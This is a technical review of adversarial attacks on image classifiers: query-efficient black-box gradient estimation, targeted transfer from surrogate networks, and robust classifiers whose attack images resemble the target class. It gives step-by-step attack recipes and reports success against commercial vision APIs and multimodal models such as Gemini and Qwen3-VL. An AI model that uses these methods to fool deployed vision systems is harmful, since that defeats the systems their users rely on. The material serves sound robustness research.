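Xu and colleagues got a more suggestive result when they reran the structured attack on ResNet using only the most influential squares. The average L2 norm fell from 1.25 to 1.13 and the largest change from 0.105 to 0.087. A perfect search should not normally find a better solution when it has fewer options, so the first run had probably stopped before finding the best one. But we cannot credit the improvement to sparsity alone, because the second run used information from the first about which squares mattered,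 and the attack minimised a weighted sum rather than either of these measures.

### Priors that save queries

The evidence is much stronger when the attacker can only query the model. Estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time on Inception-v3 would take 268,204 queries per image, one for the original and one for each of its 268,203 values. A common alternative, natural evolution strategies (NES), measures the loss in random directions and combines the results. Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is close to the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand.

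But the attacker does know something. Gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues use both regularities in an untargeted attack, the Bandits method that Tariolle and Yger later tried with fixed targets:

1. Keep a running estimate v of the gradient from the previous step.
2. Draw a random direction u and form two candidates, one slightly towards u from v and the other slightly away from it.
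3. Query the loss a short distance from the image along each candidate.
4. Move v towards the candidate that raised the loss more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
5. Change the image along v and repeat.

The attack uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels by storing one number per tile and colour in v. It enlarges v to full size before each query. With tiles 10 pixels wide, v would hold about 2,700 numbers for Inception-v3 instead of 268,203.

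Ilyas and colleagues tested 10,000 ImageNet images, allowing up to 10,000 queries for each. Under L-infinity, the results were:

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries when successful | Average queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, no prior | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Previous gradient as prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

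On the images where NES succeeded, the second attack needed 30% fewer queries. Its overall average is slightly higher than that of NES because it includes harder images on which NES failed. Under L2, using both priors reduced the failure rate from 34.4% to 15.5%. The priors reduce the number of queries needed for each gradient estimate, so the attack can take more useful steps before its queries run out. A white-box attacker already has the exact gradient, so it would not gain the same advantage.

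If the model returns only a label, another network can supply the prior. The attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a ray from the original image into the region of a wrong class. It uses binary search along this ray to find the distance to the boundary, then looks for a direction with a shorter distance.

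Sign-OPT, an earlier method, tilts the ray slightly and queries the label at the old distance, which shows whether the boundary is now nearer or further away, but not by how much. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 random directions, Ma and colleagues' formula gives a typical cosine similarity of only 0.20 between the estimated and true gradients. If a surrogate network supplies a direction with a similarity of 0.5, their method, Prior-OPT, raises the estimate's similarity to about 0.53.

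Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into one, using one query per direction. It then runs binary searches to measure how quickly the distance changes along this combined direction and along each surrogate's direction, and weights the directions accordingly. Prior-Sign-OPT saves queries by measuring only the sign of the change along the surrogates' directions, as Prior-OPT does for the random ones.

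They tested both methods on a vision transformer, using ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation over 1,000 ImageNet images, so lower values are better:

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no prior | 25.3 | 4.6 | 41.9 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
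| Prior-Sign-OPT | 23.9 | 4.0 | 38.4 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Prior-OPT | 11.3 | 3.6 | 40.0 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Prior-OPT more than halved the untargeted perturbation after 2,000 queries. In the targeted attack it helped slightly at first, but after 20,000 queries its perturbations were about 50% larger than those found without a prior. Ma and colleagues count an attack on images of this size as successful if the perturbation's L2 norm is below about 12.3, so the average Prior-OPT perturbation was too large to count as a success.

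One possible reason is that the same ray can lead to different classes in different networks. If a ray reaches the target class in the victim but not in the surrogate, Ma and colleagues choose a new target class for the surrogate. The prior may then describe the boundary of the wrong class. Their formula also compares estimates made from the same number of directions, without counting the extra queries that Prior-OPT uses for binary searches.

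The choice of surrogate matters as well. In untargeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT reached an average L2 norm of 9.9 after 10,000 queries. Prior-OPT reached 9.6 with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, 4.9 after adding ConViT, and 2.6 with five surrogates. ConViT's gradients were probably a better guide than ResNet-50's because ConViT is transformer-based, like the victim, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

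## When the attack fools one model and fails on another

An attacker who cannot query the victim model has to compute the whole perturbation on a surrogate model. The surrogate then usually predicts the target label with near certainty, but the victim often still predicts the source label or a third class.

### Why a win on the surrogate may not carry over

Suppose the surrogate and the victim both give the dog photograph logits of 8 for dog, 6 for fox and 1 for teapot, and the attack changes the surrogate's logits to 3, 4 and 9. If the victim's logits move in the same directions but only 30% as far, they end at 6.5, 5.4 and 3.4, and the victim still predicts "dog". If its dog and teapot logits move half as far and its fox logit doesn't change, they end at 5.5, 6 and 5, and the victim predicts "fox".

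The attack moves the victim's logits less than the surrogate's because it followed the surrogate's gradient. A small perturbation changes each of the victim's logits by roughly the dot product of the perturbation and that logit's gradient. Any part of the perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate adds little or nothing to this product. The surrogate's loss does not distinguish such parts from the useful ones, so the attack overfits to the surrogate. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) attributes weak targeted transfer to this overfitting and to a lack of information about how images of the target class are distributed.

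Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch in the networks' features. For each of 1,000 images, they listed the 100 other images with the most similar features in each network, then computed how much pairs of lists overlapped. Two unrelated lists would share about 10% of their images. The surrogate's and victims' lists shared 42% on clean images, but 12% after an attack that transferred badly. The victims' lists after the attack shared 32% with their own clean versions. The perturbation therefore changed the victims' features considerably, but not in the same way as the surrogate's.

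### A chosen label against any wrong label

A perturbation that fails to produce the target label can still cause a wrong one, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Liu and colleagues measured both outcomes on the same targeted images. On a network trained on stylised pictures, a basic attack with momentum produced the target label for 0.5% of the images, but 51.6% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly received some wrong label. Some of these errors may come from the size of the change, since the budget was 16/255, which is usual for transfer attacks but twice the common white-box budget of 8/255.

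Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels for a picture. They submitted 100 images computed on four networks together. With the plain logit loss, the target class appeared among the labels for 18% of the images, and the correct class disappeared for 51%. With cross-entropy, the target class appeared for 7%, while the correct class still disappeared for 51%.

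One reason for the gap may be that networks use similar parts of an image to recognize the source class but different parts to recognize the target class. *Everywhere Attack* illustrates this with class activation maps. An attack on VGG-16 added evidence for "marmoset" to the lower part of a flower crown, but ResNet-50 used the lower right of the picture for that class. An attack can suppress the source class by damaging evidence that most networks use, but to promote the target class it has to add evidence where an unknown network will respond to it.

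In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compare targeted and untargeted attacks on twenty convolutional networks. On the networks used to compute them, the attacks had almost identical average success rates, 87.06% for targeted and 87.07% for untargeted. When PGD images were transferred to other networks, targeted attacks succeeded more often than untargeted ones, at 75% against 46%.

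The study's tables give one success rate per attack, without separating the target label from other wrong labels. If any wrong label counts as success, the equal rates don't show how often attacks reach a chosen class. If only the target label counts, a transfer rate of 75% for plain PGD contradicts the other experiments on ImageNet networks. Neither reading explains why DeepFool, whose perturbations barely cross the boundary, scores 92% on other networks. The numbers would make more sense as the share of images still classified correctly. Attacks that transfer badly would then score high, and so would the largest networks, as they do in the tables. This is only an inference, but the study is still only weak evidence that a chosen label is as easy to reach as any wrong one.

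### Three losses, 20 steps and 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues showed that many experiments on the transfer of targeted images had stopped too early. Researchers had given targeted attacks the same short runs as untargeted attacks, which reach their best transfer rate quickly. These runs were typically 20 steps or fewer. Before 2020, most researchers thought targeted images would hardly transfer unless the attacker trained extra networks for each target class.

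They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, each with a prescribed target class, a budget of 16/255 and steps of 2/255. All the attacks combined momentum with two ways of varying the image or its gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the victims gave the target label this often after 20 and after 300 steps:

| Loss | DenseNet-121, 20 steps | DenseNet-121, 300 | VGG-16, 20 | VGG-16, 300 | Inception-v3, 20 | Inception-v3, 300 |
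|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 42.6% | 17.3% | 30.4% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | 26.7% | 54.7% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Plain logit | 29.3% | 72.5% | 24.0% | 62.7% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

After 20 steps, the three losses perform almost equally well on DenseNet-121. After 300, the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy, whose gradient has shrunk by then. Short and long runs can also rank losses in opposite orders. In a test with several surrogates, some of them similar to the victim, the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss did better than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but worse after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%).

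Which loss transfers better also depends on the target class, so testing only easy targets can lead to the wrong choice of loss for hard ones. When the target was the second most likely class for the unmodified image, cross-entropy transferred better than the logit loss, at 89.9% against 83.8%. When the target was the least likely of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy fell to 25.1% and the logit loss only to 52.8%.

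Transfer also needs a large perturbation budget. An attacker with white-box access rarely needs 16/255, but one who depends on transfer may fail with less. In a separate comparison with ten target classes, halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 44.5%.

Attacks between some pairs of networks transfer much better in one direction than in the other. With the logit loss, 62.7% of attacks made on ResNet-50 succeeded against VGG-16, but only 11.2% succeeded in the reverse direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts between layers in ResNet and DenseNet make them better surrogates, and that Inception-v3 resists attacks because of its complicated design. They did not test either explanation.

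### Momentum, smoothing and random resizing

The attacks in these experiments change PGD in three places. Written together, one step is

gᵢ₊₁ = μ·gᵢ + W ∗ ∇L(T(xᵢ), t) / ‖W ∗ ∇L(T(xᵢ), t)‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ₊₁) )

- **Momentum** is the running total g, in which the factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients remains.
- **Translation** is the kernel W, a small grid of weights that blurs the gradient. Averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image would have nearly the same effect but take much longer.
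- **Random resizing** is the transformation T. At each step, the program shrinks or enlarges the image by a random amount, pads it, and computes the gradient through that change.

Zhao and colleagues achieved substantial targeted transfer with random resizing alone, while momentum or translation alone hardly helped. They note that the resizing changes at every step, whereas the blur used in the translation method stays the same. Momentum steadies the search but doesn't provide better information about the target class.

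Resizing the image during the attack works much like expectation over transformation, which is used against randomised defences. The perturbation has to raise the target class's score at many sizes, so a pattern that depends on the exact pixel grid stops helping. For example, a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels vanishes when the image's width and height are halved by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. A broad shape survives, and another network is more likely to respond to it.

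Liu and colleagues later separated these effects more clearly by attacking ResNet-50 for 900 steps and testing the images on 14 other networks. Seven were convolutional and seven were based on transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. With momentum and translation alone, these networks assigned the target label in 0.8% of cases on average, so extra steps help little without a random transformation. The usual resizing raised the figure to 22.4%. A wider range of sizes, larger and smaller than the original, raised it to about 57%. Of the other simple transformations, shearing and changes of perspective did best, at just under 49%.

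One proposed explanation for the advantage of scaling is that most vision networks are trained on randomly cropped and resized photographs, so they learn to recognise objects at many sizes. A perturbation that works at many sizes on the surrogate exploits something the victim has probably learned too.

### The return of the source label

Even when the surrogate gives the source class almost no probability, the victim may still give it a high one. *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this restoring effect with a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird. The surrogate, ResNet-50, gave "bulbul" a probability of 0.96. An attack towards "church" lowered that to 0.0, but the victim, Inception-v3, still gave "bulbul" a probability of 0.87 for the attacked image.

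The picture still contains the original evidence for the bird, and the attack only cancels ResNet-50's response to it. Cross-entropy also stops pushing the source class down once its probability on the surrogate is near zero, although fooling the victim may require a much larger push. Zeng and colleagues found that other classes also carry over from the surrogate to the victims. Classes ranked 2 to 500 on the surrogate had higher average probabilities on the victims than those ranked lower, both before and after the attack.

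They therefore add suppression to the logit loss. For most of the run, their attack minimises

L = −(zₜ − 0.2·zₛ)

which keeps lowering the source class's logit however small its probability has become. For the last quarter of the run, the attack also suppresses the ten other classes with the highest scores. Many of these resemble the target. If the target is "bulbul", for example, they may include "jay", and pushing "jay" down could push "bulbul" down with it. To avoid this, the attack computes the gradient h of the ten classes' combined logits and removes the part that lies along the main gradient q:

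h⊥ = h − (h · q / ‖q‖²) · q

It then adds half of h⊥ to q. To first order, this doesn't undo progress on the main loss, though taking only the sign of each value afterwards weakens this guarantee.

### Whether suppression helps or wastes effort

The margin loss pushes down the strongest rival class as hard as it pushes up the target. Attacks that used it transferred worse than attacks that used the logit loss, so Zhao and colleagues consider suppressing rival classes unnecessary. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported an average difference of about 20% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

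Suppressing the source class can interfere with promoting the target, because each pixel value can move in only one direction. Suppose raising a pixel raises the logit of the target, teapot, at a rate of 0.3 and that of the source, dog, at a rate of 0.5. The plain logit loss raises the pixel. A loss that weights both classes equally lowers it, since 0.3 − 0.5 is negative, and this reduces the teapot's logit as well as the dog's. With a weight of 0.2 on the dog, the result is 0.3 − 0.1, which is positive, so the pixel is raised again. Light suppression reverses the direction only of pixels that affect the source class much more than the target.

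The two results are therefore compatible. Zhao and colleagues tested full-strength suppression of whichever rival class was strongest on the surrogate, which is often no longer the source class late in an attack. Zeng and colleagues tested mild suppression that always included the source class. The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss outperformed cross-entropy, but the improvement may not come from suppression, because the triplet term, which does the suppressing, was introduced together with a new loss for the target.

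Mild suppression brings only a small gain. Over the twelve pairs of networks that Zeng and colleagues tested, it raised the average targeted success rate from 21.8% with the logit loss to 23.3%. The rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, but the improvement on Inception-v3 was always less than one percentage point. When three networks served together as surrogates and the fourth was the victim, suppression raised the average from 65.0% to 67.9%. Using three surrogates made far more difference than suppression did. It raised the logit attack's success on Inception-v3 from 9.1%, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, to 30.7%.

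### Spreading the target and averaging the path

Different networks rely on different parts of an image, so *Everywhere Attack* tries to add features of the target class to every part. At each step, it divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, and makes nine extra images that each show one block on a plain background. It then computes one gradient that moves all nine and the full image towards the target class.

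To test the idea, the paper measures how much of the victim's most active area for the target class overlaps with the surrogate's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, this share rose from 38% to 65%. Part of the rise may reflect a larger active area on the surrogate, since a map that covered the whole picture would score 100%. The transfer rates are better evidence. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the method raised the logit attack's success rate from 9.1% to 22.3% on Inception-v3 and from 13.4% to 28.8% on a Swin Transformer.

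The method needs gradients for ten images per step instead of one, and extra gradients help other attacks too. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over ten random copies per step raised an older transformation method's success rate on transformers from 42.5% to 63.6%. The extra computation could therefore explain some of the gain from attacking every block.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, improve a finished attack image with a few more steps that adjust its activations in a middle layer of the surrogate. After 160 ordinary steps, they estimate which of these activations support the target class in the attacked image and which support the source class in the original. The further steps strengthen the first group and weaken the second, again with a weight of 0.2 on the weakening. They found that the search circles the edge of a region that transfers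 well, so they combine the images along the path instead of returning the last one, giving each image 0.8 times the weight of the next.

Transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the logit attack succeeded 9.1% of the time without the extra steps in the middle layer, 15.8% with an earlier version of them that returned the last image, and 18.7% with the new version, which uses averaging. The middle-layer steps therefore account for more of the gain than averaging does. The new version also estimates the important activations differently, so some of the last 2.9 points may come from that change.

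### Scaling attacks and transfer to transformers

Liu and colleagues built their attack, S4ST, around random scaling. Before each gradient, it changes the image in three ways:

1. Divide the image into six blocks.
2. Rescale each block separately, with a probability of 90%. Shrunken blocks get a black border, and enlarged ones show only a part of the original.
3. Flip the whole image or randomly alter its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue.

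Scaling the whole image gave an average success rate of 58.2% on the 14 victims. Adding the flips and colour changes raised this to 76.8%, and working in blocks as well raised it to 83.0%. To choose the settings without using any victim network, the researchers measured how well the attacked images still worked on the surrogate after simple transformations. The 50 pictures they used for this did come from the test collection.

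S4ST's success rate was 92.3% on the convolutional networks and 73.8% on the transformers. Inception-v3 gave the target label for 85.9% of the images, whereas every attack in Zhao and colleagues' comparison had stayed below 10% on it. Its earlier resistance was due more to the weakness of those attacks than to its design. VGG-16 also proved usable as a surrogate, with an average success rate of 76.8% on convolutional victims.

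The type of surrogate still matters. When Liu and colleagues computed the images on a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, success rose to 81.6% on other transformers but fell to 50.3% on convolutional networks. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's type would do better with ResNet-50 or a mixture of surrogates.

Comparing success rates from different papers can make a new method look better than it is. In the *Everywhere Attack* experiments, a method that mixes in features from other images reached 41.4% on Inception-v3 and 41.5% on Swin. In Liu and colleagues' test with ten target classes, the same method reached 81.7% and 72.3%, while S4ST reached 86.2% and 88.0%. Much of the gap between S4ST's rates and the earlier 41% rates therefore comes from the targets and the rest of the set-up. In Liu and colleagues' test, S4ST averaged 77.7% over all victim models, compared with 71.6%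 for the best method that had learned from 1.2 million training images. So missing information about the target class, the second cause named in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, is probably not the main obstacle.

The images also fool systems not designed as ImageNet classifiers. Images computed on ResNet-50 succeeded in 69.6% of cases against the image services of Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and images computed on several surrogate models succeeded in 91.7%. An attack counted as a success if the labels returned by the service included the target or a similar label, such as "ducks" for "goose".

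Liu and colleagues tested four models that process both images and text, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked each model to describe the picture and then choose among six labels: the source, the target and four random ones. The models chose the target in 58.2% of cases when the attack used one surrogate and 83.8% when it used several. A choice among six labels is easier to influence than an open description, because a model that detects some trace of the target has few other labels to choose from. But Qwen3-VL never chose the target for the unmodified images, so the perturbations did cause its errors.

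### Surrogates with a little robustness

An attacker can also improve the surrogate instead of the search. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon computed attacks on versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. The smallest budgets were tiny. An L2 norm of 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

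With the plain logit loss, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255 for the attack, the targeted success rates were:

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (image–text model) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

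Making the surrogate slightly robust helped the attack against every victim. Greater robustness helped against the two transformers but hurt against the convolutional networks. Springer and colleagues explain this by the features that networks use. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns that other networks may not share. Slight adversarial training makes the surrogate depend less on its own fragile patterns, so the attack has to change features that many networks use. A very robust surrogate does not use most fragile patterns, including those that ordinary victims still rely on, so the attack leaves them unchanged.

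To test this, they also made perturbations that cause an image's activations in the layer before the logits to match those of another image. Perturbations made with slightly robust surrogates transferred to other networks much better than those made with ordinary or very robust ones. This supports the explanation because it shows many features changing together, not just one vulnerable label. All the surrogates were versions of ResNet-50, so the best amount of robustness may differ for other architectures.

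The ordinary surrogate's 43.6% on Inception-v3 is more than four times the figure from Zhao and colleagues, although both studies used the same loss, budget and number of steps. The studies used different images and trained networks, and Springer and colleagues applied random affine transformations, which can also rotate or shear an image. Comparing results within Springer and colleagues' table is therefore much safer than comparing results between the two papers.

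In their paper on averaging, Zeng and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with an even smaller L2 budget of 0.01. The logit attack's success rate rose from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception-v3 and from 70.0% to 78.6% on DenseNet-121, but fell from 61.9% to 55.9% on VGG-16. A slightly robust surrogate usually helps, but an attacker with several surrogates should test more than one.

### Natural-looking images that do not transfer

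Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, found that attacks built on diffusion models transferred very poorly, even when they nearly always fooled the surrogate. This is surprising if robust, recognisable features transfer well, because images from generative models might be expected to have such features.

Each method produced 780 images, from 26 animals and objects and 30 target classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DiffAttack, an existing method, edits a photograph inside a diffusion model. The paper's own method instead generates a new picture of the same animal or object, for example in another pose. It makes ten candidates and keeps one with the highest rank for the target class. If several tie, the cautious version keeps the one with the lowest target probability on the surrogate, and the aggressive version keeps the one with the highest.

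| Method | Target ranked first by ResNet-50 | Target in DenseNet-161's top five | Target in Inception-v3's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes only | 1.15% | 1.41% | 0.90% |
| DiffAttack | 84.23% | 7.44% | 3.08% |
| New picture, cautious choice | 97.82% | 3.85% | 1.28% |
| New picture, aggressive choice | 97.82% | 11.54% | 4.74% |

The transfer columns use an easier standard than the first column. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target was among the top five labels, because it so rarely came first on another network. Even by that standard, the cautious version did little better on Inception-v3 than the colour attack, which hardly ever reached the target on its own surrogate.

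A realistic picture can evidently depend on details that only the surrogate associates with the target class. Success on the surrogate is also a poor measure of how well an attack transfers. In the last two rows, both versions fooled ResNet-50 equally often, but choosing the candidates with the highest target probability tripled the success rate on DenseNet-161. An attacker who needs transfer should therefore keep increasing the target's lead after the surrogate's label has changed, and test the image under random resizing before relying on it.

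## Targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

During adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an attack has just altered, each with its correct label. Targeted attacks that stay within the usual limit on how much they can change an image then usually fail. Attacks allowed to make much larger changes can succeed, but the altered image often shows visible features of the target class, so it is no longer obvious that the classifier has made a mistake.

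### How often a small budget still works

The most robust CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* found in the RobustBench ranking correctly labels 93.6% of unmodified images and 75.28% after AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks change the label from correct to wrong for about 18% of the test images. AutoAttack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, so the same attacks aimed at a single class would normally succeed less often. As of July 2026, the newest CIFAR-10 entries in the ranking dated from 2024.

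The usual budget for this ranking on ImageNet is 4/255. Its 30 ImageNet networks average 46.69% robust accuracy, and the best network that Melamed and colleagues attacked with MALT in 2024 kept 59.84%. This robustness reduces accuracy on unmodified images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### What a larger budget produces

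In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks, mostly with budgets far above those used in training. Their restricted ImageNet merges some of the original classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Data | Norm | Budget in training | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
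| MNIST | L2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 32/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | L-infinity | 1.3/255 | 64/255 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Attacks on ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the originals, while attacks on adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like another class. The attacks were untargeted, so that class resulted from the search and was not chosen in advance.

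Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, found that targeted attacks have the same effect and used them to make pictures. They ran PGD under L2 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To generate a picture from scratch, they drew the starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class. The starting image is a blurred patch with roughly the right colours, and the attack adds the details. PGD could also turn a photograph or a rough sketch into a picture of the chosen class. The classifier used for the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so making recognisable pictures of a class doesn't require a very accurate classifier.

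Two standard measures of picture quality gave conflicting results. The ImageNet pictures had an Inception Score of 259, better than the 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are adversarial images, which often transfer to other classifiers, so the score probably overstates their quality.

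A targeted attack can only add features that the classifier has learned. When Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a network with L-infinity perturbations to tell horses from zebras, the attack failed to turn one animal into the other convincingly. They suggest that a network may rely on the background for such an easy task and learn little about the animals.

### Why the perturbation resembles the target

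Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value as an image. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other parts of the object that matter to a person. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each only slightly more likely to have the same sign as y than the opposite sign. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the average.

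An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is less accurate without an attack, at 95%, but it keeps that accuracy until the attacker can change a feature by 1, about 17 times as much. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy in this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

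The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 individually weak features, which would look like noise in a picture. The robust classifier's gradient lies entirely in the strong feature. If image classifiers behave similarly, attacks limited to small perturbations fail against a robust one because weak features no longer affect its output, while attacks allowed larger perturbations succeed by changing the strong features. A targeted attack would do this by drawing parts of the target class into the image.

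Tsipras and colleagues add that people ignore small changes to pixel values, so a network trained to ignore them should be closer to human vision. This is plausible, but a network could ignore every change too small for people to notice and still respond to large changes that people find meaningless.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes a narrower condition. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A change can move a picture along this part, towards another natural-looking picture, or off it, into noise. The paper attributes aligned gradients to networks being more robust to changes off this part than to changes along it. It measures alignment by comparing a network's gradient with a separate estimate of the direction in which the image would become more probable as a natural picture. Alignment was highest at intermediate robustness.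 It was poor in networks with very little robustness and in networks trained to be excessively robust, which also lost accuracy.

### Whether robustness causes alignment, or the reverse

Aligned gradients don't depend on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which trains a network on noisy images and combines its answers for many noisy copies of each picture. Maximising a target class's score again produced pictures that resembled the class.

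In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) reversed the experiment by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. This made the classifiers considerably more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness. Adding the same objective to adversarial training also improved its results. This is good evidence that the two properties are related. However, these networks acquired their alignment through one kind of training, so the result doesn't guarantee that a network with aligned gradients from another source is robust.

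Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that attacks can transfer well between robust networks of different designs, but poorly between a robust and an ordinary network of the same design. This indirectly supports the idea that robust networks rely on similar features.

Most of the evidence about human perception in this work consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) criticizes the whole literature on alignment with human vision for this.

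### Target features from ordinary classifiers

Ordinary classifiers can also yield recognisable patterns if one perturbation has to work on many images. In 2020, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, computed such perturbations from 256 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, none of them from the target class. One further image, the seed, gets extra weight, and changing it gives a different pattern for the same class. Each round goes as follows:

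1. Apply the current perturbation to the seed and 31 of the other images.
2. Compute the gradient towards the target class for each image, and combine the gradients so that the seed counts for half.
3. Turn running averages of these gradients into a step. Try it forwards and backwards, and keep the direction that gives the images the higher average target probability.
4. Shrink the perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds 10.
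5. Stop once the average target probability reaches 0.8.

A second procedure then sharpens the pattern. It feeds the perturbation itself into the network's convolutional layers, multiplies the areas that strongly activate them by five, and sets the rest to zero. The main loop then resumes, and the sharpening repeats every 50 steps until step 300.

On VGG-16, the results contained shapes that people can associate with targets such as "nail" and "centipede". ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 gave similar results. These perturbations are not large, since a norm of 10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by less than 7 grey levels.

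Averaging over images probably explains much of the effect. Suppose each image's gradient has a part of length 1 that all images share and a part of length 5 that depends on the particular image. For one image, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the shared part is 0.20. If the image-specific parts point in random directions, averaging over 256 images shrinks them to a length of about 0.31, and the similarity rises to 0.95. The averaged gradient is then mostly the shared part, which raises the target's score on nearly any photograph.

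Jalwana and colleagues conclude that their patterns drastically weaken the argument that ordinary networks see differently from people. The patterns do show that an ordinary classifier has learned visible features of its classes, and that an attacker can extract them without a generative model. But the ordinary network may also respond to fragile patterns, as in the artificial task, and an attack on a single image can still use those. The sharpening step also favours compact shapes over scattered noise. The experiment measured neither how well people recognise the patterns nor whether the networks resist small perturbations.

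*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of the work, used a similar method to give a whole source class one target label. For example, a single perturbation caused most photographs of ostriches to be labelled "zebra", including photographs that weren't used to create it. With a budget of 15/255, the average success rate over ten pairs of classes ranged from 71.0% on Inception-v3 to 86.4% on MobileNet-V2. The attack was also meant to leave other classes unaffected, but 24% to 37% of their images received the target label too. Much of each perturbation therefore seems to promote the target regardless of what the photograph shows. When the researchers removed the budget, features of the target class appeared repeatedly across the perturbation.

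Akhtar and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to generate and repair whole images. They explain that these networks encode global structure and texture more clearly than ordinary networks, which would need further help for such tasks.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

If robust classifiers produce recognisable attack images, it is tempting to treat such images as a sign of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made this an explicit hypothesis: a model whose attack images usually make sense to people will also be robust. They built a defence to support it, from three components:

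- **Several resolutions.** The network receives four versions of a CIFAR image at once, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on each side and enlarged again. Each version has random noise, a small random shift and slight changes to contrast and colour.
- **Predictions from many layers.** A small linear classifier reads a label from each intermediate layer. When an ordinary attack made the last layers see the target class, most earlier layers still saw the source class.
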